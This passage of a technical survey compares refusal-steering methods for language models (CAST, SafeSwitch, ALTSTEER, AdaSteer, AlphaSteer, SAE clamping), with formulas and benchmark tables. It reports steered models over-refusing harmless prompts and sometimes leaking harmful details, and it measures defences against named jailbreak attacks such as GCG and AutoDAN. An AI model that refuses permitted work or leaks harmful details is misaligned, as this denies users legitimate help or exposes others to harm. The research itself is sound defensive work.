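In some layers, harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the test must be s < θ. On Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

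Lee and colleagues find these settings with a grid search. They compute the scores of all the training prompts at each layer, usually in the first half of the model, and then try every combination of layer, threshold and direction of comparison. The search can also combine layers, opening the gate if any one of them passes. The winner has the highest F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of steered prompts that are harmful, and the recall R is the share of harmful prompts that CAST steers. A gate that opens for 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones has P = R = 0.9, and therefore an F1 of 0.9. A gate that is always open would score 0.67 on the same prompts, so F1 values not far above that mean little.

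With the gate at an early layer, the method can check the prompt and steer the answer in one pass. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks the prompt at layer 7 and adds the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24. The grid search doesn't cover those later layers or the strength λ, which the researchers tuned by hand. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search accounts for most of that time.

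Once the gate works, an operator can adjust θ to make the policy stricter or looser without computing any new vectors. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this but did not study it further.

### Results on seven models

The CAST evaluation used 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector added every time, and with the gate controlling when the vector was added.

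| Model | Harmful: none | Harmful: always | Harmful: gated | Harmless: none | Harmless: always | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
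| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate loses some refusals of harmful prompts but removes nearly all the over-refusal. Refusal of harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 percentage points on the first three models and by 6.6 points on Zephyr. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had put through full safety training, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

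The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were everyday tasks, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and they came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench questions. The scoring was also generous. It counted any answer containing words such as "harm", "illegal" or "consequences" as a refusal, so a model that complied and added a warning would have passed.

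CAST did less well in later tests. *ALTSTEER* reran it on Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 93.6% to 87.6%. The steered model scored 37.8% on AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean no change, so the gate must have opened on many ordinary requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) traces one such failure to mathematics problems, which fall on the harmful side of the threshold. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) repeated the grid search to detect toxic text on three small models, the best F1 scores were only 70% to 73%. On Gemma 2 2B, the gate often stayed shut and toxicity hardly fell.

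### Combining conditions into rules

An operator can compute several condition vectors and join them with "or". To refuse both hate speech and requests for legal advice, the rule is:

steer if s(hate) passes its test or s(legal) passes its test

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, the hate-speech condition is met when the score at layer 7 is above 0.013, and the legal condition is met when the score at layer 4 is below 0.03. The model checks both conditions in the same pass, and either one can switch on the same refusal vector.

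CAST offers a way around the problem that Joad and colleagues found, in which a refusal direction built from hate speech also made the model refuse unrelated prompts. The refusal vector can be completely general because the condition vector selects the topic. Lee and colleagues built conditions for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. Llama 3.1 8B already refused crime planning and hate speech, and they made it refuse legal and health questions too while it still answered ordinary ones. They also found that rules that add refusal can interfere with rules that reduce it in the same model.

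GPT-4o wrote the training prompts by adapting the same ordinary instructions to each category. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" for one category and "Write three actions for a heist" for another. This made the topics unusually easy to compare because it kept differences in grammar out of the condition vectors, but real users' requests vary much more and often touch on two categories at once.

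Reversing the comparison switches the intervention on for every prompt outside a category. A company that runs a health assistant could compute a condition vector for health questions and have the model refuse any prompt that doesn't match it, without listing every other subject. The approach also worked on topics absent from the training data, including gambling, financial advice and malware.

Restricting a model to one category works better for some categories than for others. A model restricted to hate speech, which would be useful only as a test, refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions. To explain this, Lee and colleagues used a separate model to turn prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between each category's prompts and those of all other categories. The more distant a category was, the better the restriction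 worked. Legal questions share much of their subject matter with questions about crime, money and privacy, so their activations probably overlap, and any threshold that admits most legal questions will admit some of the others too. For most of the categories, CAST worked better than a written instruction to answer only one category.

### Changing what the gate detects

A gate for harmful prompts also turns steering on for many requests that the model would have refused anyway. In its version of CAST, *PatchBench* (2026) starts from harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, because only those need correction.

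Other researchers have replaced the fixed similarity test. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a trained classifier to protect models in languages for which they have little training data. The method adds a refusal direction, computed from a language with plenty of data, when the classifier judges a prompt harmful, and takes that direction away when it judges the prompt harmless, which should reduce over-refusal. For Qwen and Gemma, calibrating the classifier required no examples from the languages with little data. *GAPS* (2026) instead puts a gate on each number in the activation, so that the method changes a number only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted concept than under the wanted one.

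### SafeSwitch: predicting whether the model will comply

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, start from the observation that a harmful answer requires two things: the request must be harmful, and the model must go along with it. When they plotted activations in two dimensions, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly at right angles to the boundary between refusal and compliance. They therefore trained a separate probe for each. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, and these have two layers and fewer than a million parameters. SafeSwitch multiplies their outputs:

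p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

The gate opens when the product exceeds 0.5. For a harmful request that the model is about to answer, the product might be 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, so the gate opens. If the model is already likely to refuse, the product might be 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and SafeSwitch does nothing. Two moderately confident warnings may not open the gate, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Han and colleagues note in an earlier draft that users can adjust the threshold.

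Harmfulness depends only on the request, so the harmfulness probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt. The compliance probe reads it after the model has generated three tokens, because compliance becomes clearer once the answer has begun. Combining their predictions gave an F1 above 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and above 87% on all four models tested. Using more tokens improved the score only slightly.

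SafeSwitch also differs in its intervention, which replaces the output head instead of adding a vector to the activations. The output head is the matrix that converts the last activation into probabilities for the next token. The replacement is a copy trained on refusals written by GPT-4o. It contains about 6% of the model's parameters, and the rest of the model is unchanged. SafeSwitch is a hybrid of steering and fine-tuning because a test on the activations selects between two sets of trained weights.

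The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered before and after the change. AlpacaEval here is the win rate against reference answers from GPT-4.

| Model | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% | 32.6% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5% → 61.5% | 37.9% → 34.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0% → 54.0% | 28.6% → 27.0% |
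| Ministral 8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% | 37.7% → 32.2% |

These results depend on the gate. With the refusal head on all the time, Llama answered only 36.5% of the XSTest prompts and Ministral 2%. Even with the gate, over-refusal rose by 9 to 24 percentage points. In *ALTSTEER*'s rerun, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by 15 points on Llama and 22 on Qwen.

The probes' mistakes help to explain this. They wrongly predicted a harmful answer for 21% of XSTest prompts and 10% of AlpacaEval prompts, but for only 1% of simple factual questions. The false alarms included questions about killing a mosquito and about bombing an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3, so a better-designed gate can still mistake dangerous words for dangerous requests. The probes also missed a harmful request placed in a list of harmless ones. Another request they missed was for a sign promoting Shinto,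 which SORRY-Bench counts as unsafe because the benchmark covers religious promotion, though many operators would be happy for their model to answer it.

The SORRY-Bench figures probably overstate how well the method works, since Han and colleagues used that benchmark to train both the probes and the refusal head. With a head trained only on TrustLLM, another safety benchmark, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 6.6% with a head trained on both. A head trained only on SORRY-Bench cut harmful answers on TrustLLM from 19.2% to 8.9% on Llama, but barely helped on Qwen (28.1% to 26.1%) or Yi (36.8% to 34.3%). On four other safety tests, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered fell from between 4% and 13% to between 0% and 4%.

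SafeSwitch also raised the share of Llama's refusals that gave a reason or a suggestion from 33% to 70%. Qwen and Ministral already gave one in about 95% of their refusals.

### ALTSTEER: offering an alternative after refusing

*ALTSTEER* makes the wording of the refusal its main aim. Its gate compares the activation at the end of the prompt with the refusal direction r in every layer, and averages the results:

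s = average over all layers of cos(x, r)

The gate opens when s is positive. Because ALTSTEER's r contrasts refusal with compliance, a positive score suggests that the model is already likely to refuse. ALTSTEER should therefore do little against a jailbreak that has made refusal unlikely. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates on four sets of harmful prompts changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. SafeSwitch, by contrast, intervenes when the model seems about to comply.

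Averaging over the layers makes the gate more selective. On Llama, 96% of the prompts that opened it were harmful, but it opened for only 77% of harmful prompts. A gate that used only the steered layer opened for almost every prompt on Qwen2.5 7B. Of the five thresholds tested, zero worked best on both models, but lowering it to just −0.1 cut the gate's accuracy on Qwen from 92% to 44%.

A second direction represents the difference between a bare refusal and a constructive one. The researchers gave the model harmful prompts with two different instructions. One asked for a single sentence of refusal and nothing else, and the other asked for a refusal, a reason and a safe alternative. They subtracted the average activations and removed the part of the result that lay along r, as Wang and colleagues did with false refusal. If a is the resulting vector, the activation at token i of the answer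 becomes

x′ = x + λᵣ(1 − √(i/T)) r + λₐ(1 + √(i/T)) a

where T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. On Llama, λᵣ is 1.5 and λₐ is 1.0. At the start of the answer the two strengths are therefore 1.5 and 1.0. By token 128 they are 0.75 and 1.5, so the push towards refusal fades while the push towards an alternative grows.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model refused while also offering something constructive, such as an explanation or a safe substitute. It also includes a simple alternative, in which the system detects a short refusal and asks the model to rewrite it more helpfully.

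| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama with ALTSTEER | Llama with rewriting | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen with ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 34.1% | 62.1% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| AdvBench | 12.9% | 79.0% | 89.8% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 16.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 13.0% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Llama improved greatly, while Qwen already gave constructive refusals and had little room to improve. Both models answered about as many XSTest prompts as before. The method by Ghosh and colleagues, which steers towards safe content without requiring a refusal, scored only 15% to 37% on three of these test sets with Llama. It scored 92% on MaliciousInstruct, an outlier that the paper does not explain.

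Longer answers also give the model more chances to reveal something harmful. On Llama, 18.0% of the responses that offered an alternative contained harmful details, compared with 8.6% for the untreated model. Responses offering an alternative also became three times as common, so the share of all harmful prompts that led to an alternative with harmful details rose from about 2% to 13%. In one example, steering with the alternative direction alone led the model to offer a toy version of an attack on a login system. Combining the two directions reduced such leaks but did not eliminate them. The share of harmful prompts that received a safe alternative still rose from 22.4% to 61.1% on Llama, but it fell slightly on Qwen, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

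The rewriting method matched or beat ALTSTEER on all four test sets. It works without access to the model's activations, so a customer of a closed model could use it. It needed an average of 1.61 model calls per prompt in this experiment, but only short refusals trigger the second call, so the extra computation on ordinary traffic should be small. The comparison did not measure how often the rewritten answers contain harmful details.

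## Learning an intervention that leaves harmless prompts unchanged

A gate adds either the whole refusal vector or nothing, so a harmless prompt just above the threshold gets the full push towards refusal, while a jailbreak just below it gets none. Two later methods calculate a separate push for each prompt. AdaSteer measures the prompt along two directions and uses those measurements to set the steering strength. AlphaSteer replaces the vector with a matrix whose output should be close to zero for harmless prompts.

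### AdaSteer: a strength for each prompt

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, start from three groups of prompts: harmful ones that the model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and harmless ones that it answers. If μ is the average activation of the answered harmful prompts, the two directions are

d₁ = average(refused harmful) − μ

d₂ = average(answered harmless) − μ

The first points towards refusal and the second towards harmlessness. A new prompt with activation x has a position along each:

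a₁ = (x − μ)·d₁

a₂ = (x − μ)·d₂

To learn how hard to push, the team steered answered harmful prompts along d₁ at various strengths and recorded what it took to make the model refuse each one. Prompts that lay further against d₁ needed a stronger push, and the relationship was almost a straight line. The team then looked at harmless prompts that the model refused by mistake, and recorded how strong an opposite push each one needed before the model answered it. This gives two formulas:

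λ₁ = w₁a₁ + b₁

λ₂ = w₂a₂ + b₂

The paper calls the fitting procedure logistic regression, but the formulas are straight lines, with upper and lower caps on both strengths because extreme values can make the output break down. The intervention is

x′ = x + λ₁d₁ + λ₂v

where v = (d₁·d₂)d₁, with its sign reversed if adding it doesn't make the model more willing to answer. Since v is a multiple of d₁, AdaSteer measures each prompt along two directions but moves it along only one.

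The second measurement matters because the refusal direction alone puts some prompts in the wrong order. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average position along d₁ is −51 for ordinary AlpacaEval requests and −26 for jailbreaks made by GCG, an algorithm that appends optimised text. By d₁ alone, the ordinary requests appear to need the stronger push towards refusal. The order is right along d₂, where the ordinary requests average +6 and the GCG jailbreaks −17. Harmless XSTest prompts therefore get an average λ₁ of 0.08 and λ₂ of 0.32, while jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which writes prompts with a genetic algorithm, get 0.22 and 0.03.

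Zhao and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak. Steering raised the average defence success rate from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose to 91.9% from a reported 38.1%, although the seven results behind that lower figure average 44.6%. With steering, Llama and Gemma also answered more of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while Qwen answered fewer (91.1%, down from 95.0%). Qwen's activations for jailbreaks and harmless prompts barely differed along d₂, and the researchers credit its good results to further tuning on a validation set.

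Removing the second push hardly changed Llama's defence rate, but it reduced the share of dangerous-sounding harmless prompts the model answered from 97.8% to 74.4%. With a plain reversal of d₁ in place of v, the share was 95.2%. This is unsurprising if both vectors lie along the same line, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from adjusting the strength.

All seven attacks disguised requests from AdvBench, one of the collections the team had used to compute the directions. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how the method handles new disguises than of how it handles new kinds of harm.

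### AlphaSteer: from a vector to a matrix

Plain steering adds λr to every activation. *AlphaSteer* instead adds

x′ = x + λΔx

where Δ is a square matrix, with 4,096 rows and columns for Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying x by Δ produces a vector that depends on the prompt. The aim is for Δx to be close to zero when the prompt is harmless and close to r when it is harmful. As before, r is a difference in means between refused and answered prompts. Each steered layer has its own r and its own Δ.

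The method restricts the matrix to protect harmless prompts, then fits it to the harmful prompts as well as that restriction allows.

### Finding directions that harmless prompts barely use

The operator runs many harmless prompts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each as a column of a matrix H_b. If ΔH_b = 0, the intervention doesn't change any of these activations. The directions at right angles to every column of H_b form a null space, and Δ satisfies the condition if it acts only on the part of an activation that lies in that space.

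The eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ show where such directions lie. For an eigenvector u of length one, the eigenvalue is

uᵀH_bH_bᵀu = Σ (u·x)²

where the sum runs over all the harmless activations. An eigenvalue of zero means that no harmless activation has any component along u. With real data and enough prompts, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so AlphaSteer keeps the share p of directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The researchers set p to 0.6, which keeps about 2,460 of Llama's 4,096 directions. A larger p leaves more room to respond to harmful prompts but admits directions that harmless prompts use more.

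Unlike the calculation of principal components in earlier methods, this one does not subtract the average activation first. Activations usually share a large common part, and Δ multiplies the whole activation, including that part. By keeping the average, the method also avoids directions that all harmless prompts share.

If the columns of Û are the directions that the method keeps, the matrix

P = ÛÛᵀ

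removes everything else from an activation. AlphaSteer then requires Δ to have the form Δ̃P, where Δ̃ is any matrix of the same size. A familiar harmless activation has almost nothing left after multiplication by P, so Δ̃ has almost nothing to act on.

### Fitting the matrix to harmful prompts

The operator now places the activations of harmful prompts side by side in a matrix H_m. A second matrix, R, has the same number of columns, and every column is r. The best Δ̃ minimises

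‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The first term measures how far the pushes on harmful prompts are from r. The second penalises large entries in the matrix, because these could fit the training prompts closely but react wildly to new ones. The constant α sets the balance, and the researchers use α = 10. This is regularised least squares, also known as ridge regression.

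No gradual training is necessary, since the minimum has a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ̃ to zero gives

Δ̃(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ) = RH_mᵀPᵀ

and therefore

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix on the directions that P keeps and returns zero on the others. The matrix has no ordinary inverse because P discards some directions.

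Because every column of R is the same, the result is simpler than a matrix of 16.8 million entries suggests. The formula always produces a matrix of the form Δ = rwᵀ, where w is a single vector, so that

x′ = x + λ(w·x)r

AlphaSteer always pushes along r, as in plain steering, and varies only the size of the push. The score w·x should be near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. AlphaSteer is in effect a gate without a threshold, since prompts with intermediate scores get a partial push.

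*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* raises a reasonable concern that AlphaSteer is prone to overfitting when data is scarce. The paper's reason is that AlphaSteer has to learn a number of parameters proportional to the square of the activation's length, but with identical targets, the fit determines only w, which has 4,096 entries for Llama. That is still enough to overfit a few hundred prompts.

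### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose all the harmless training activations lie on the first axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (5, 0). Their second coordinate is always zero, so P keeps only the second coordinate of any activation. Let r = (4, 1), as in the earlier example of plain addition. We fit the matrix to one harmful prompt, whose activation is (3, 2).

P turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), and the fit has to send this to (4, 1). If we ignore the penalty for now, the answer is

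Δ = [ 0 2 ; 0 0.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. In the shorter form, w = (0, 0.5). With λ = 1, three prompts receive these pushes:

| Prompt | Activation x | Score w·x | Push Δx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, used in the fit | (3, 2) | 1.0 | (4, 1) |
| Harmless, familiar | (5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, unfamiliar | (5, 0.8) | 0.4 | (1.6, 0.4) |

The intervention does not move the familiar harmless prompt, whereas plain steering would have moved it by the full r. The unfamiliar prompt has a small second coordinate that never occurred in the harmless training data, so the intervention moves it by 40% of r. Whether the model then refuses depends on how close the prompt already was to refusal.

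Adding the penalty shrinks every push. With α = 1, the non-zero entries of Δ fall to 1.6 and 0.4, the harmful prompt gets 80% of r, and the unfamiliar harmless prompt gets 32%. Raising λ to compensate would increase both pushes by the same factor.

A well-disguised harmful request might be at (4, 1). Without the penalty it would get 50% of r, only slightly more than the unfamiliar harmless prompt. The method can distinguish the two only as well as the second coordinate separates them. It guarantees protection only for prompts whose activations resemble those in the harmless training set, not for all harmless prompts.

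### Comparison with the plain vector and CAST

*AlphaSteer* reports experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with seven jailbreaks, most of them also used in AdaSteer's evaluation. Four tests measured the effect on harmless use: XSTest, AlpacaEval, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table shows the results on Llama for jailbreaks and XSTest.

| Method | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
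|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Plain vector | 100% | 4.0% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% |

The plain vector blocks every jailbreak by making the model refuse almost everything. AlphaSteer's defence success rate is 8 points lower, but it preserves nearly all the answers to harmless prompts. It beats CAST by only 1.2 points on XSTest, but CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests. The researchers attribute this to CAST's gate opening for mathematics problems.

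The AlphaSteer team ran the rival methods itself, and results from such reruns can vary widely. CAST blocked 80.6% of jailbreaks in the team's tests, but 63.4% when Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same Llama model, even though three people worked on both papers. The slightly different attacks may explain part of the gap. In the earlier run, CAST stopped none of the prompts written in cipher, so replacing one attack with another can change the average by many points. Results for Jailbreak Antidote varied even more. Shen and colleagues reported that it blocked 78.1% of attacks on Gemma 2 9B, but it blocked 41.6% in the AdaSteer evaluation, which used other attacks.

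A badly placed threshold can therefore reduce CAST's mathematics score to zero, but this need not happen with every version of the method. *PatchBench* tuned its own CAST gate for the same Llama model and found that accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.07 percentage points. MMLU includes some mathematics, but it is a weak test of this failure. In the same experiment, adding the plain vector to every prompt lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 6.2 points, even though the model then refused about half of a set of harmless prompts. So a gate could open for many mathematics questions without lowering the MMLU score much.

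### Dependence on the harmless data

AlphaSteer's harmless training data included mathematics, so its mathematics results alone can't show whether the method protects subjects missing from that data. The researchers repeated the experiment without the mathematics data, and the steered model kept most of its ability to solve mathematics problems. This suggests that a subject can be protected without appearing in the training data. Mathematics problems presumably share most of their directions with other harmless text, and P removes those directions regardless of which subject they came from.

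The protection needs a large and varied set of prompts. With only 3,000 harmless prompts, the model's answer rate on safe XSTest prompts fell to 58%. The activations from 3,000 prompts can span at most 3,000 directions, which is fewer than any of the three models has. The remaining directions look unused because the sample is too small, and other harmless prompts may well use them.

The team also fine-tuned a model to refuse, using the same data. The fine-tuned model had a defence success rate of 68.6%. Training it took 20 minutes, while computing AlphaSteer's matrices took 90 seconds. This result supports the claim that steering can make better use of a given dataset, at least against these jailbreaks. However, the comparison covers only one training recipe, and Guan and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared DPO with other kinds of steering.

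AlphaSteer also offered some protection against attacks adapted to the defence. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested it on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

### Tests on closely related prompts

*PatchBench* (École Polytechnique) is an outside test of both methods. For each model, the researchers collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, then used another model to write 29 variations on each. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its wording, spelling, punctuation or language. Five keep the prompt's structure but ask for something harmless, and five use the same dangerous words in a harmless question.

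The researchers trained the steering methods on the same harmful prompts where possible and tuned them by the same procedure. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless variations that it did not refuse.

| Model | No steering | Plain vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
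| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

AlphaSteer beat CAST on both measures for all four models, which supports the original paper's ranking. Its best result was on Qwen, where it blocked nearly as many harmful prompts as the plain vector and lost only 4 points on harmless ones. AdaSteer was slightly better than AlphaSteer on Mistral, and on Gemma it blocked far more harmful prompts but also mistakenly refused more harmless ones.

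The result was much worse on Llama, the model used for the headline comparison. AlphaSteer made it refuse 26% of the harmless variations, although the original paper found a loss of only about one point on XSTest. Most of the mistaken refusals were of prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure, and few were of prompts that only reused its dangerous words. XSTest consists largely of short questions with dangerous words in them, so testing on it would not reveal this failure.

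The worked example suggests a likely explanation. The harmless data in this test came from Alpaca and CoCoNot, which contain mostly plain requests. A harmless prompt with an unusual layout, such as a block of multiple-choice options, may have a component in directions where those requests have almost none. If the harmful training prompts share the layout, the fit can learn to treat that component as a sign of harm. An operator could add harmless prompts with the same layouts to the training set, but would first have to know which layouts cause the problem.

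AlphaSteer also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 points on Llama, 4.9 on Qwen, and more than 10 on both Mistral and Gemma. CAST lowered it by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. CAST changes nothing when its gate stays shut, whereas AlphaSteer makes at least a small change to almost every activation, and small changes at many layers can add up. The choice between them therefore depends on the prompts the model receives. AlphaSteer did better on harmless prompts close to a known attack, and CAST did better on the MMLU questions, which resemble no attack.

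### Other ways to grade the push

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* also varies the push, but it learns from unwanted and neutral examples together. At each layer it trains a logistic regression, a classifier whose output h(x) lies between 0 and 1, to recognise unwanted text. It then mixes the original and steered activations:

x′ = (1 − h(x))x + h(x)T(x)

Here T can be almost any steering method. A token with h = 0.1 moves a tenth of the way to where T would put it. Unlike h, AlphaSteer's score w·x is unbounded, so a prompt unlike the training data could receive more than the whole of r, or be pushed in the wrong direction. The classifier also scores each token separately, so the method can respond when an answer turns toxic halfway through. In the paper's experiments on toxic text, this method reduced toxicity more than AlphaSteer and preserved more of the model's general ability.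 Those experiments do not show which method would be better at producing refusals.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space idea to models that also take images, where an attacker can place the jailbreak in a picture.

### Larger models

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and found large gains in jailbreak defence at every size, but they did not test models above 30 billion. *PatchBench* has since tested AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer raised refusal of harmful prompts from 18.0% to 79.7%, the highest of any method, but the share of harmless variations that the model did not refuse fell from 98.6% to 74.8%, the lowest of any method. With AdaSteer, the model refused 73.6% of harmful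 prompts and did not refuse 84.2% of harmless variations. With CAST, it did not refuse 94.6% of harmless variations, but it refused only 44.6% of harmful prompts. The learned methods still work on this larger model, but AlphaSteer causes mistaken refusals about as often as it does on Llama 3.1 8B.

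## Finding refusal features without labelled pairs

Every method described so far starts from labelled prompts, usually sorted into harmful and harmless or into refused and answered. Some researchers look for a direction elsewhere, such as in features learned from unlabelled text, in the model's neurons or in a single example. They often call these methods unsupervised, which is usually true of finding the direction, but tuning and testing it still require labelled prompts.

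### Training a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE requires a large body of text but no labels. The operator runs the model on the text, records the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE to rebuild each one:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E turns an activation x into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, which gives z. The columns of D are the features' directions, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is their sum, weighted by z, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the average squared distance ‖x − x̂‖².

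In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE of this kind for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already had extensive safety training. The SAE has 24,576 features, eight times the number of values in an activation, and k is 32. Because so few features can be active for each token, training favours directions that recur across many texts, and some of these correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. Training does not identify which features concern refusal, so researchers have to find them afterwards.

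The team placed the SAE after the sixth layer, where its training loss was far lower than at other layers. Arditi and colleagues chose their layer by measuring the effect on refusal. An SAE may reconstruct a layer's activations accurately even where steering works poorly, so another layer might have given better results.

### Holding one feature at a fixed value

To steer with an SAE, the operator sets one feature's value to a constant c, leaves the other features alone and rebuilds the activation. Researchers call this clamping. Because the SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, O'Brien and colleagues add the missing part, x − x̂, back in. If the chosen feature has the value zⱼ and the direction dⱼ, the result is

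x′ = x̂ + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ + (x − x̂) = x + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

The rebuilt activation cancels out, so clamping is the same as plain steering along dⱼ, except that the strength c − zⱼ varies from token to token.

This variation does nothing to protect harmless prompts. Suppose c is 12, and a refusal feature has the value 5 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one. The variation adds 7 to the feature on the harmful prompt and 12 on the harmless one. Both end up at 12, so later layers can no longer use this feature to distinguish the prompts. Plain addition would have preserved the difference of 5.

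### From one prompt to one feature

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusal features in a single refusal. They asked Phi-3 Mini to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. When it refused, they listed the features that were active on at least two tokens of its answer and found fewer than 100.

A feature can be active during a refusal without causing it. One feature on the list, for example, turned out to concern Western philosophy. Researchers often interpret features using descriptions written by a language model, but these would not have shown which features cause refusal either. They summarise the texts on which a feature is active, which may not reliably predict the effect of amplifying it.

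The team therefore tested the candidates on a random sample of 250 questions from WildGuard. They clamped features to 12, because outputs usually began to change only above 10, and measured how often the model refused. Several features increased refusal. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect, and the team used it in the main experiments, clamped to 10 and 12.

The single prompt reduced 24,576 features to fewer than 100, and the 250 questions were used to choose among those. Finding the direction itself took no contrast set. But choosing a value meant weighing refusals of unsafe prompts against refusals of safe ones, so the operator needed to know which questions were safe. Arditi and colleagues used 320 labelled prompts to compute and select their direction, so the reduction in labels is small. The sweep also produces up to about 25,000 answers, and an operator needs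 an automatic judge to sort that many into refusals and other responses.

### Results on Phi-3 Mini

The table compares the two clamp values against no treatment and two alternatives. One is a system prompt that advises the model to consider safety before it responds. The other, attention steering, makes 64 of the model's attention heads concentrate on that system prompt.

| Treatment | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
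|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

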